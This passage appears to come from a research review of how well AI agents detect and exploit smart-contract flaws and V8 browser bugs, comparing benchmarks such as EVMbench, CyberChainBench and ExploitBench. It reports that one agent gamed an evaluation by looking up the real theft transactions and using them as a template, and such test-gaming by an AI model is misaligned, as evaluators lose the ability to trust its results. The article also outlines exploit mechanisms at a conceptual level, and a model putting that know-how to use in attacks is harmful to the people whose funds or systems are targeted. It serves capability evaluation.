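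The 93.3% also excludes attacks where the tool failed before it queried the language model. The published percentages imply that only 30 of the 42 custom cases reached the language model and that DeFiScope detected 28 of them. If the other 12 count as failures, the success rate falls to 67%, compared with about 91% (48 of 53) for standard price models. Missing source code and software errors explain some of this gap, so it is not a clean measure of how much harder custom prices are to understand.

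The attacks that DeFiScope missed because of its method were deep in other ways. Eight spanned multiple transactions, while the tool examines each transaction separately. One of these, on a project called INUKO, lasted 48 hours. Two more required exact calculation, including the $16 million theft from Indexed Finance, whose pricing formula used exponents. DeFiScope's model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is far weaker than current models, so we can infer little about today's agents from its trouble with calculation. But a stronger model alone would not fix the tool's inability to analyze transactions together.

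More recent work has reduced the gap in detection. Cao and colleagues combine a transaction's record with the code of the contracts involved. Their system detected 222 of 225 attacks with 96.1% precision, which implies about nine false alarms. It also detected all 18 attacks in a separate test on incidents from 2026.

These results are impressive, but both systems start from a transaction that an attacker has already designed. A reviewer who reads a contract before any attack has to work out which donation, trade or message would distort the price. High scores for recognising attacks are therefore weak evidence that the underlying flaws have become easy to find.

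Public lists of incidents are also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues ran DeFiScope on 968 suspicious transactions from a security company and confirmed 147 price-manipulation attacks, 81 of them previously unknown. Benchmarks built from public reconstructions may therefore overrepresent the price-manipulation attacks that drew attention.

### From one missing check to several markets

In each price incident, a contract relied on a number that poorly reflected an asset's value. The incidents differ in how much a reviewer had to consider to see that this could happen. The table includes Euler for comparison because its missing check did not involve a false price.

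| Incident | Assumption that failed | What a reviewer had to consider together |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon, 2025 | Only authorised users can set prices. | The permissions in one upgrade |
| Euler, 2023 | Users who give away part of a deposit can still cover their debts. | One function and the platform's rule on debt |
| Makina, 2026 | A pool's current price is safe to use for valuing investments. | A valuation script, the trading pools and the share price |
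| Cream, 2021 | Nobody gains by giving tokens away. | The lending platform, the collateral token and the contract that received the gift |
| UwU Lend, 2024 | A median of many prices is hard to move. | Five pools, the price formula and the rules on borrowing and liquidation |
| Moonwell (MAMO), 2026 | Collateral will sell for about its market price. | Lending limits and the amount of trading elsewhere |
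| Hydration, 2026 | A price update that the system accepts is genuine. | The lending contracts, the oracle's messages and the compatibility layer |
| Ostium, 2026 | The systems that supply prices are secure. | The contracts and computers outside the blockchain |

UwU Lend's flaw took much more reasoning to find than Euler's, but Euler lost $197 million, about ten times as much. Simple attacks are much more common. Of the 95 attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 49 followed one basic pattern, in which the attacker buys a token, its price rises and the attacker sells it. Those 49 attacks cost $55.3 million in total, less than half of what Cream alone lost. An agent could therefore recognise most cases of price manipulation by learning a few patterns and still miss some of the most expensive ones.

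The deeper flaws were hard to find for different reasons. Finding the UwU Lend flaw took many steps of reasoning, but all the information needed was on the blockchain. Moonwell's MAMO loss has a short explanation, but a reviewer needed market information to see the risk. At Makina, the hard part may have been realising that a particular script needed review. These differences affect what a benchmark can test. A fork can reproduce the pools and contracts behind the UwU Lend attack, which gives an agent a fair chance to find that flaw, but it can't reproduce the break-in at Ostium because the compromised systems were not on the blockchain.

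## Finding a flaw and profiting from it

To profit from the flaw in UwU Lend, an attacker had to notice that a median of prices could move, then work out trades and loans that would bring in more than they cost. These are different abilities, and an agent may have one without the other. When nobody tells the agent what the flaw is, its chance of success is

P(profit) = P(finds the flaw) × P(profit, once it has found the flaw)

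An agent may score low on deep flaws because it fails to find them or because it fails to profit from them. Since OpenAI and Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026, researchers have disagreed about which of these limits agents.

### The case that discovery is the bottleneck

EVMbench's exploitation task requires an agent to drain money from contracts on a local blockchain. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, more than double the 33.3% scored by GPT-5, which was released just over six months earlier. When work on the benchmark began, the best models exploited fewer than 20% of the critical bugs, according to Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026).

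Detection scores were much lower. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6% of the flaws that human auditors had reported. Peng and colleagues quote EVMbench's developers as concluding that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

Others repeated this reading. The security firm Cantina wrote in *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* that "the final mile of exploitation executes reliably" once an agent has the right environment and a clear objective. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the exploitation rate rose from 63% to 96% when agents received hints about where a flaw was.

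However, the detection score covers 120 flaws and the exploitation score only 24, spread over 16 tasks. (Published figures differ slightly, so some accounts give 120 flaws and 72.2% where OpenAI gives 117 and 71.0%.) An agent without hints has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, so an exploitation score of 71% implies that GPT-5.3-Codex found at least roughly that share of the 24. When Peng and colleagues ran the same model on all 120, it found between 22% and 29%, depending on the scaffold and settings. Either the 24 flaws were easier to find than the rest, or the agent searched harder when it had an attack to complete.

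OpenAI's observations suggest that persistence mattered. Agents did best at exploitation, where the goal was explicit and they could keep trying until they had drained the funds. In detection, they sometimes stopped after reporting one flaw, although most projects contained several. They may therefore have missed some flaws that they could have found if they had kept looking.

The effect of hints is also less clear than The Decoder's summary implies. Peng and colleagues cite an intermediate result for GPT-5.2, which scored 62.5% on exploitation without hints, 76.4% when told the mechanism of the flaw, and 95.8% with additional hints about the grading. The description of the flaw added about 14 percentage points, and the grading hints added another 19. If discovery were the main obstacle to exploitation, the description should have produced most of the gain.

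On patching tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% when it was told which mechanism was broken. The Decoder reports a score of 39% without hints. EVMbench's results therefore support its developers' conclusion much more strongly for repairing contracts than for exploiting them.

### What agents found in audit-contest code

Peng and colleagues reran EVMbench's tasks between February 28 and March 8, 2026. They tested 26 configurations (combinations of model, scaffold and settings) on detection and 15 on exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 again led detection with 47.5%, and the next-best configuration scored 37.5%.

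The exploitation results were harder to reproduce. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, well below OpenAI's 71%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61.1%. Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once and reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which may not always serve exactly the same model as the developer. With only 24 flaws, a few lucky or unlucky runs can also change a score a lot.

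Results for individual projects say more about depth than the averages do:

| Project | Task | What the flaws involved | Configurations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canto | Detection | A well-known pattern | 26 of 26 |
| Abracadabra | Detection | A price oracle, rounding, a pool's starting balance and flash loans | 4 of 26 found any of the four flaws |
| Coinbase Smart Wallet | Detection | The same instruction on different blockchains | 1 of 26 |
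| Sequence | Detection | Rules for signatures across nested calls | 0 of 26 |
| Curves | Exploitation | Missing permission checks and fee rules | 0 of 15 exploited all three flaws |

The easiest detection tasks involved missing permission checks or simple reentrancy. The average score on two of them, besides Canto, was 88%. The hardest involved subtle rounding errors, records that became inconsistent over several steps, or rules specific to one project.

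Agents tended to miss flaws like the one in Coinbase's wallet. A wallet could have several owners, and the instruction to remove one identified that owner by position in a list. Anyone could repeat the instruction on another blockchain, where the list might differ, and remove the wrong owner. The code worked as intended on any single chain. Only Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the danger, and it recommended the fix the developers made, which was to identify the owner directly.

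The same model did much worse on Sequence, another wallet project. It examined the mechanism that contained one of the two flaws and reported that it was secure. At Abracadabra, a lending project, it found two of the four flaws, including one that no other agent found, but every agent missed the rounding error. The code rounded down where it should have rounded up, much like the mistake at Balancer.

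A language model graded the detection reports, so a poor grader could have distorted these results. Peng and colleagues tested the grader on altered reports. It accepted all 120 that still identified the right flaw and three of the 120 that did not. Errors that rare cannot explain the difference between Canto and Sequence.

Curves, a trading project, allows a direct comparison because it contained both shallow and deep flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited the missing permission checks and drained some of the money. It failed to exploit the other two flaws, which required manipulating how the project split its fees. It scored 0.93 out of three points, and no other agent scored higher.

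No agent fully solved two other exploitation tasks either. One involved reentrancy in reNFT, a service for renting digital collectibles. Agents usually recognise reentrancy easily, but exploiting it can still require an attack they haven't seen before.

An agent's detection score did not predict its exploitation score. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 in detection but tied for fourth of 15 in exploitation, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth in detection and tenth in exploitation. Across the 15 configurations tested on both tasks, the Spearman's rank correlation between the published scores is about −0.2. With so few configurations, eight of them variants of two GPT models, this is indistinguishable from no correlation. Noise from single runs would weaken a real correlation, so better data might show a positive one.

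Detection has since improved. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested models available in late May 2026 on the same 120 flaws. Without extra guidance, GPT-5.5 found 65.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 found 51.7%.

The flaws the agents found were worth less on average than the ones they missed. GPT-5.5 found 79 flaws with an average contest reward of about $1,400, compared with about $2,700 for the 41 it missed. Opus 4.8 found just over half of the flaws, but these accounted for only 26% of the reward money. Rewards are a rough measure of difficulty because they depend partly on the size of each contest's prize fund, but we would expect this difference if the missed flaws were harder for people too.

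These agents also reported many flaws that the auditors had not. Only 79 of GPT-5.5's 274 findings (29%) matched a known flaw, as did 20% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the others may be real, but a thief would have to work out which ones, and the surest way is to attempt the attack. An agent that is bad at exploitation therefore gets less value from the flaws it finds.

### New incidents, many discoveries and no profits

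Many bugs found in audit contests are never exploited in real thefts. Also, about 36 of EVMbench's 40 projects date from before August 2025, so the models may have seen the answers. The 22 later incidents that Peng and colleagues gathered avoid both problems. Each involved a single serious logic flaw that had caused a confirmed loss.

They tested eight configurations on detection. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded incidents (65%). GPT-5.3-Codex found it in 13 of 22 (59%), and Opus would have the same percentage if its two ungraded incidents counted as failures. The best score was higher than on the contest code, but each incident had only one flaw to find, so an agent lost nothing by stopping after one correct discovery.

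Here too, agents found shallow flaws more often than deep ones. In six incidents, all or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaw, which was a clear error in the arithmetic or control flow of one function. Only one agent found each of five other flaws, and no agent found another four. These harder flaws typically involved interactions between several contracts, or assumptions about how far one project could trust another.

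In one hard case, a contract expected a trading pool to call one of its functions, but the function did not check that the caller was the pool. The flaw looked simple and involved very little code, but only Claude Opus 4.6 noticed it. Finding it required knowing how the exchange's pools communicate with other contracts. GLM-5 inspected the same contract and reported unrelated problems.

To test exploitation, Peng and colleagues gave five agents a fork and six hours per incident, with no hints, and counted any net profit as success. None of the 110 attempts made a profit.

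The agents spent most of their time reading code and checking balances without settling on a plan. They often did not understand the other contracts the target depended on. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others could not combine loans, permissions and trades into a complete attack.

Peng and colleagues write that this result directly contradicts EVMbench's conclusion about discovery. In The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), Yajin Zhou, one of the three researchers, argues that AI should handle "breadth" and people "depth". Zhou co-founded the security firm BlockSec, which has a commercial interest in agents not replacing human auditors. OpenAI has the opposite interest because it sells the models.

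The complete failure is hard to interpret because it includes the easy incidents. Nearly every agent could find the flaws in six of the incidents, which were simple, recognisable mistakes, yet all 30 attempts to exploit them failed. Depth alone cannot explain these failures, so some obstacle common to all the incidents probably contributed, such as working with the state of a real market or raising the tokens needed for an attack. Peng and colleagues accept that their stricter conditions explain part of the difference from EVMbench, but they also see a real lack of ability.

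Other tests on forks support this suspicion. By the time Xiao and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had already exploited contracts that were attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but those agents started with ample capital. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited the contracts from all 12 recent incidents in their test, with eight tries at each.

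The sample also limits what we can conclude from a score of zero. If the 110 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 2.7%, with 95% confidence. But the five agents faced the same 22 incidents and were likely to fail on the same ones. Counting only the 22 incidents raises the upper limit to about 13%. Even that limit is low, so the result is strong evidence that these agents rarely succeed under these conditions. It can't show whether deep flaws are harder to exploit than shallow ones, because the agents scored zero on both.

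### Twenty cases of price manipulation

*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, an April 2026 study by Park and Gleason for the investment firm a16z crypto, covers 20 price-manipulation incidents on Ethereum from DeFiHackLabs. Park and Gleason chose price manipulation because an attacker who has recognised the flaw still has to assemble several economic steps, whereas a missing permission check leads fairly directly to theft.

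The agent was GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It received a blockchain fork from the time of the theft, the target contract's address, and an instruction to find the price-manipulation flaw and write a working attack. Park and Gleason counted a profit of more than $100 as success.

At first, the agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. Park and Gleason then discovered that it had been looking up later transactions, including the original theft, and using them as a template. When they hid everything after the chosen block and repeated the test, the agent succeeded in only two cases.

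With only two successes in 20, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 32%. The low result is still notable because GPT-5.4 may have been trained on some of DeFiHackLabs' reconstructions. If so, it could seldom use them to make a profit.

Park and Gleason next gave the agent written guidance drawn from the same 20 incidents, to test the upper limit of its performance. Success rose to 14 cases, or 70%. The guidance covered every type of flaw in the test, so the agent should have come close to 100% if lack of knowledge were the only obstacle.

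The 70% is therefore not an estimate of how the agent would do on new incidents. Park and Gleason generalised the guidance so that it would not just repeat each case, but they leave open whether it would help with other projects. The result does show that, with guidance, the same model using the same tools could carry out many attacks that it had failed to construct alone.

Whenever the attack failed, the agent had correctly named the central flaw. Park and Gleason conclude that finding a flaw and building an attack are "qualitatively different capabilities". This is good evidence that knowing the flaw was not enough to build an attack. It is weaker evidence that detection is easy, because the instruction already included the type of flaw, price manipulation, and the contract to inspect. The agent only had to work out how the price could move. Peng and colleagues' agents had no such help,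 and the best one missed about a third of the flaws.

The agent failed in several ways. In some cases it considered each source of profit separately and missed that combining them would be profitable. In others it looked for the profit in the wrong place, or tried one way of moving a price, failed, and wrongly concluded that the price could not be moved. Sometimes it found the right strategy but abandoned it because it underestimated the profit.

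### Missing ability or giving up too early

Park and Gleason originally required a profit of $10,000. Even in incidents where the real losses exceeded $1 million, the agent would stop after estimating that it could not make $10,000. When they lowered the requirement to $100, the agent pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. They infer that some of the failures were caused by poor profit estimates rather than a lack of ability.

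They do not report how many more cases succeeded, so the effect is hard to judge. A lower threshold also turns some failures into successes automatically, since an attack that earns $500 fails under the higher threshold but passes under the lower one. The change in the agent's behaviour is more informative than the change in its score, because an agent that stops early may have been close to a workable attack.

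Other results also suggest effort mattered. Some of Peng and colleagues' agents gave up after repeated failures, and OpenAI saw agents stop searching after finding one flaw. On EVMbench's exploitation tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and between 17% and 29% at the three higher settings. Peng and colleagues suggest the model may have overthought simple attacks. But these were single runs, and the highest setting did better than the two in the middle, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

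If agents often give up on attacks they could complete, repeated attempts should help. An agent with a chance p of success on each independent attempt has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^k

of succeeding at least once in k attempts. With p at 10%, eight attempts give a 57% chance. A developer who ran each case once would therefore get a much lower figure than someone who could keep trying, even though the model was the same. But repetition does nothing when p is zero. In Peng and colleagues' test, five different agents tried each incident, and none succeeded on any, so it is unlikely that a few more runs would have changed the result very much.

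Some failures are also direct evidence of missing ability. Even with guidance that covered every type of flaw, GPT-5.4 failed in six of 20 cases. Park and Gleason describe one attack that depended on a particular combination of loans, which the agent did not think of in any run. More persistence helps an agent that doubts the right plan, but not one that keeps refining the wrong plan.

Each explanation is probably right for some cases, but the published results do not show how many. Researchers could find out by completing the attacks that agents abandoned. If a completed attack makes money, the agent gave up too early, and if it loses money, the agent was right to stop but had missed the attack that would have worked.

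Deep flaws can stop an agent at either detection or exploitation, depending on the case. Agents failed to detect many of the flaws in Peng and colleagues' set, while in Park and Gleason's study the agent knew the type of flaw and usually failed at a later step. On CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored only 33.2% on hard exploitation cases even with hints, not far above its 28% in detection.

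Giving up early is also more of a problem for deep flaws than for shallow ones. An agent that finds a missing permission check can often see at once what it could take, so it has little need to estimate whether the attack would be profitable. With price manipulation, it must compare the cost of moving a price with the gain from several later steps, and it may see no profit until the last one. An agent with poor economic judgement could therefore exploit the missing check but abandon the price manipulation, and this weakness would not show in its score on shallow bugs.

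## How scores on easy and hard cases relate across models

If agents often have weaknesses that only deep flaws expose, agents with similar scores on easy cases should differ widely on hard ones. CyberChainBench lets us check this directly, because Huang and colleagues ran ten agents on the same incidents and published a separate score for each difficulty tier.

### Ten agents on the same attacks

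The exploitation test covers 200 of the benchmark's 541 incidents. An agent receives the contract's address, the point in the blockchain's history where its fork begins, and the two hints (the flaw's type and the function that contains it). It then has 30 minutes to write an attack. It can test any number of drafts, and only the most profitable one counts.

Huang and colleagues first gave some credit for any code that compiled, but agents earned it by submitting empty contracts. Under the final rules, an attack that takes no money scores zero. The researchers ran models with their safety filters off where developers offered special access for security research, so refusals probably explain few of the low scores.

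The table gives each agent's average score, the capped ratio of its profit to the original attacker's, as a percentage.

| Model and scaffold | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 41.8 | 46.3 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 40.3 | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 40.0 | 47.6 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 39.8 | 50.5 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 39.1 | 42.7 | 13.0 |
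| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 32.9 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 26.3 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 24.7 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenCode | 13.2 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6, OpenCode | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

A score of 40 is closer to meaning full profit in 40% of cases than half the profit in 80%, because agents typically made nothing for a long time and then reached full profit within a few steps.

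Every agent scored lower on hard cases than on easy ones, but the size of the drop varied a lot. GPT-5.5's score fell by 6.6 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 26.1, although their scores on easy cases were less than a point apart.

The models would compare differently on dollar totals, which depend mostly on a few very large thefts. Over all 200 cases, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same average score (43.3 and 43.7), but GPT-5.4 made $25.3 million in simulated profit and GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million. GLM-5.1 made $35.0 million with an average score of only 24.9.

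### How closely the tiers are correlated

Huang and colleagues do not report correlations between the tiers, so the figures that follow are our own calculations from their published scores. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Unlike Spearman's coefficient, it uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

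Here x is an agent's easy score, y is its hard score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the ten agents, 30.5 and 17.6. The sums give

r = 1,013.7 / √(1,406.8 × 1,229.3) ≈ 0.77

The same calculation gives 0.81 for medium and hard scores and 0.91 for easy and medium scores. Spearman's coefficient for easy and hard scores is 0.82, so the agents also rank in broadly the same order in those two tiers.

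These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten agents. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.94. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the agents as independent when five of the ten use models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

A correlation of 0.77 means that easy scores account for about 59% of the variation in hard scores (0.77² ≈ 0.59). The straight line that fits the ten agents best is

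predicted hard score = 0.72 × easy score − 4.3

The five highest easy scores all lie between 39 and 42. For those agents, the line predicts hard scores between 24 and 26, but their actual hard scores range from 13.0 to 33.2.

A developer could use easy scores to guess which of two agents will do better on hard cases. This guess is right for 23 of the 25 pairs that match a top-five agent with a bottom-five agent, but for only 5 of the 10 pairs within the top five, which is no better than chance.

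### Range restriction

A test that separates weak agents from strong ones can still provide almost no information about differences among the strong ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height helps predict who in the general population will be good at basketball, but it is much less useful for comparing professional players, who are nearly all tall.

The effect follows from the mathematics, even if the underlying relationship is the same for everyone. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the subgroup's standard deviation on the first test divided by the full group's, the expected correlation in the subgroup is

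r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

The standard deviation of the easy scores is 12.5 points for all ten agents but only 1.0 for the top five. The ratio of the two, u, is therefore 0.08, and the expected correlation falls from 0.77 to about 0.10. The actual correlation among the top five is 0.33, but it changes to −0.72 without Claude Opus 4.6, so it is not evidence of a relationship in either direction.

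The correlation is weak among the top agents because their easy scores are too close together to predict their hard scores. It therefore does not show that skill on easy cases stops mattering for strong agents. Either way, if a new model scores 41 on easy cases, a developer can't tell from that score whether it is more likely to score 13 or 33 on hard ones.

Medium scores predicted the order of hard scores better than easy scores did. Among the same five agents, they ranked 9 of 10 pairs in the same order as the hard scores. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost identical easy scores, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.6 points higher on medium cases and also did better on hard ones. We noticed this pattern only after looking at the scores, and it involves just five agents, so it needs testing on others. It suggests that a developer with a limited budget should spend less of it on the easiest cases.

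The same problem appears outside smart contracts. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes at a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, yet the model that came second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, because the models ranked fourth to eighth had very similar scores. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found that combining several tests makes comparisons more reliable, but that comparing models with similar scores near the maximum still requires tests that separate them.

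Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a starker example from computer security, comparing GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On short, well-defined tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%. On long attack scenarios with many stages, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. The two models looked fairly similar on the short tasks, but Astra's average on the long scenarios was more than twice Sol's.

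### What the difficulty labels measure

These calculations depend on whether "easy" and "hard" describe real differences in difficulty. GPT-5.4's labels reflect the effort of writing an attack, which suits the exploitation test fairly well, since agents already know where the flaw is. But the benchmark's manual review did not cover the labels, because GPT-5.4 assigned them afterward.

Wrong labels would probably make the correlation too high. If GPT-5.4 had assigned the labels at random, for example, both tiers would contain the same mix of cases. An agent that did well on one tier would then usually do well on the other, whether or not skill on shallow bugs carries over to deep flaws. GPT-5.4 was also one of the tested models, but its scores are close to those of GPT-5.5 in every tier, so there is no obvious sign that labeling the cases helped it.

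The scores give reason to doubt that the tiers are in order of difficulty. Huang and colleagues write that "all models show monotonic degradation from easy to hard cases". Detection scores do fall from each tier to the next for all ten agents, but exploitation scores do so for only four. In exploitation, the Claude and GPT agents in the top five scored 3.6 to 10.7 points higher on medium cases than on easy ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 scored higher on hard cases than on medium ones.

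Chance could explain these reversals. If the 200 cases have the same proportions as the full collection, about 84 are easy and 94 are medium. With so few cases, a difference of up to about 15 points between a single agent's easy and medium scores would not be surprising. The agreement among four agents is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because they all attempted the same cases.

If the reversal is real, it may be because some short attacks depend on an obscure detail, while many multi-step attacks follow a familiar plan. About half of the price-manipulation attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied followed one basic pattern. A strong agent might know that pattern well and still miss an unusual condition in an "easy" case. The easy scores would then measure something other than skill on shallow bugs, and their correlation with hard scores would be weaker evidence about whether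 that skill carries over to deep flaws.

Irregular found something similar with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware that it grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the highest tier, called elite. The predicted difficulty matched GPT-6 Astra's results at the extremes, but both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones.

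Another puzzle is that scores on CyberChainBench's easy cases level off near 40%. The top five agents use models from three companies, and the cost per exploitation case ranged from $0.37 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $4.45 for Claude Opus 4.7. The agents had hints, and GPT-5.4 estimated that someone could write each attack in under half an hour, yet none scored above 42%. The benchmark as a whole does not impose this limit, since GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on medium cases.

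Some obstacle unrelated to the depth of the flaw, such as missing source code or a token that is hard to price, may have kept agents from solving many of the easy cases. If so, 40 may be close to the highest possible score on the easy tier, and a much better model would improve little there. A developer who watched only that tier could miss a large gain on hard cases. But the agents may instead have failed on different easy cases, which would leave plenty of room for improvement. Researchers could find out by checking how much the failures overlap.

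The small number of hard cases is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues do not give the number in the exploitation set, but if 11% are hard, as in the full benchmark, there are 22. Weighting each agent's scores by the full benchmark's mix of difficulties reproduces its overall average to within a point, which supports this estimate. If scores are mostly all or nothing, an agent that scores 30 on 22 cases has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 points. The 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 amounts to full profit on four or five cases.

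The range from 13.0 to 33.2 among the top five could therefore be mostly luck. If all five had the same true score of about 26 and succeeded or failed independently, we would expect their hard scores to have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the actual figure is 7.8. Because the agents attempted the same cases, chance alone should produce a spread smaller than 9 points, so some of the difference may be real. But we can't conclude from the exploitation scores that agents with equal easy scores differ in their ability on hard cases.

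Random error of this kind usually makes a correlation too low, while wrong labels probably make it too high. We don't know which effect is larger, so the true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.77.

Detection is a useful second test because it includes about 60 hard cases. By our own calculation again, the correlation between easy and hard detection scores is 0.89 across the ten agents, but −0.19 among the five with the highest easy scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest easy score, 44.1%, but found only 19.7% of the hard flaws, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, which found 36.2% of the easy ones. Exploitation showed the same pattern, with a clear relationship across all ten agents and none among the leaders, so the pattern is not limited to one small set of hard cases.

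Patching scores add very little. They are consistent with only about 18 hard cases, of which no agent repaired more than two.

### Different levels of success on the same bugs

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets with each bug, which avoids having to compare easy and hard cases drawn from different bugs. It uses 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers. Developers had already fixed all of them, and the agent receives the fix, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw.

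Most of these bugs are errors in how a program handles memory, not in prices or business rules, so the results are only an analogy for smart contracts. They are still relevant to whether success at an early stage of an attack predicts success at a later one.

The benchmark has 16 milestones in five tiers. The agent must first reach the faulty code and then trigger the bug. In the third tier, it gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from such bugs. In the fourth, it gets past the sandbox. In the fifth, it takes control of the program, and the last milestone is running code of its own choice. Software checks each milestone automatically. (The benchmark numbers the tiers in the opposite direction, with the first as the most advanced.)

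Each model had three attempts at every bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached each level at least once.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
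| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows extreme range restriction. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both reached the faulty code on all 41 bugs, but one never gained control inside the sandbox, while the other ran its own code on 18 bugs. Lee and Brumley treat this tier as a floor because the agent can find the faulty code mostly by reading the fix.

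The number of bugs triggered separated the models much better, ranging from 5 to 37 across the nine. Its correlation with the number of bugs on which a model ran its own code is 0.65, but that depends entirely on Mythos Preview. The other eight models never ran their own code, so without Mythos Preview there is no correlation to calculate. GPT-5.5 triggered almost three-quarters as many bugs as Mythos Preview, but nobody could have inferred from those two counts that GPT-5.5 would run its own code on 0 bugs and Mythos Preview on 18.

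Failure at a low tier predicts failure at a higher one, largely because the benchmark is designed so that each tier depends on the one before. Success at a low tier was a poor predictor of success at a higher one. Five of the eight publicly available models gained some control inside the sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 got past it.

Lee and Brumley argue that the failures reflect a lack of ability rather than too few turns. If the turn limit had been the main obstacle, most failed runs would have used all 300 turns, but they stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. Some models may still have given up too early, as agents did in several smart-contract tests.

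A second set of runs, in which the software gave the models guidance partway through, partly addresses this. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led the public models at this tier in the first set, fell from 16 to 8, and connection failures ended about three times as many of its runs early. Rankings in the middle of the scale depended heavily on the setup, but no public model ran its own code in either set. GPT-5.5 did so on one bug in a separate test with OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

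With coaching, Mythos Preview's count at the final milestone fell from 18 to 16. Cheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21 of the 41 bugs in at least one of the two sets.

The type of bug also mattered less for Mythos Preview. Public models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, and much worse on flaws in the compiler, which require reasoning about several stages of processing and their timing. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included six of the WebAssembly flaws, three compiler-related flaws and nine from a group of older bugs. Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of bug becomes a much weaker predictor of success once a model has the necessary reasoning ability. One model is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it is a reason to doubt that a gap between shallow and deep flaws in today's agents will persist in stronger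 ones.

Some of the shortfall on CyberChainBench's hard cases may reflect slow responses rather than poor reasoning. Its 30-minute limit could put models that run on slow servers at a disadvantage, and the effect would be greatest for long attacks. Lee and Brumley avoided this problem in ExploitBench by limiting the number of turns instead of the time. In ExploitGym, a related benchmark with a two-hour limit, some models completed about eight times as many turns as others.

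By September 2026, ExploitBench could no longer measure differences among the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have learned about the old bugs in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits.

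GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the newer model on the older test but far behind it on the recent one. Some of the recent flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, which would lower both models' scores. The recent bugs may also be harder, or the models may have done well on the older ones partly because they had seen them before. Comparing total scores can't separate these explanations.

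## What a score on known bugs can hide

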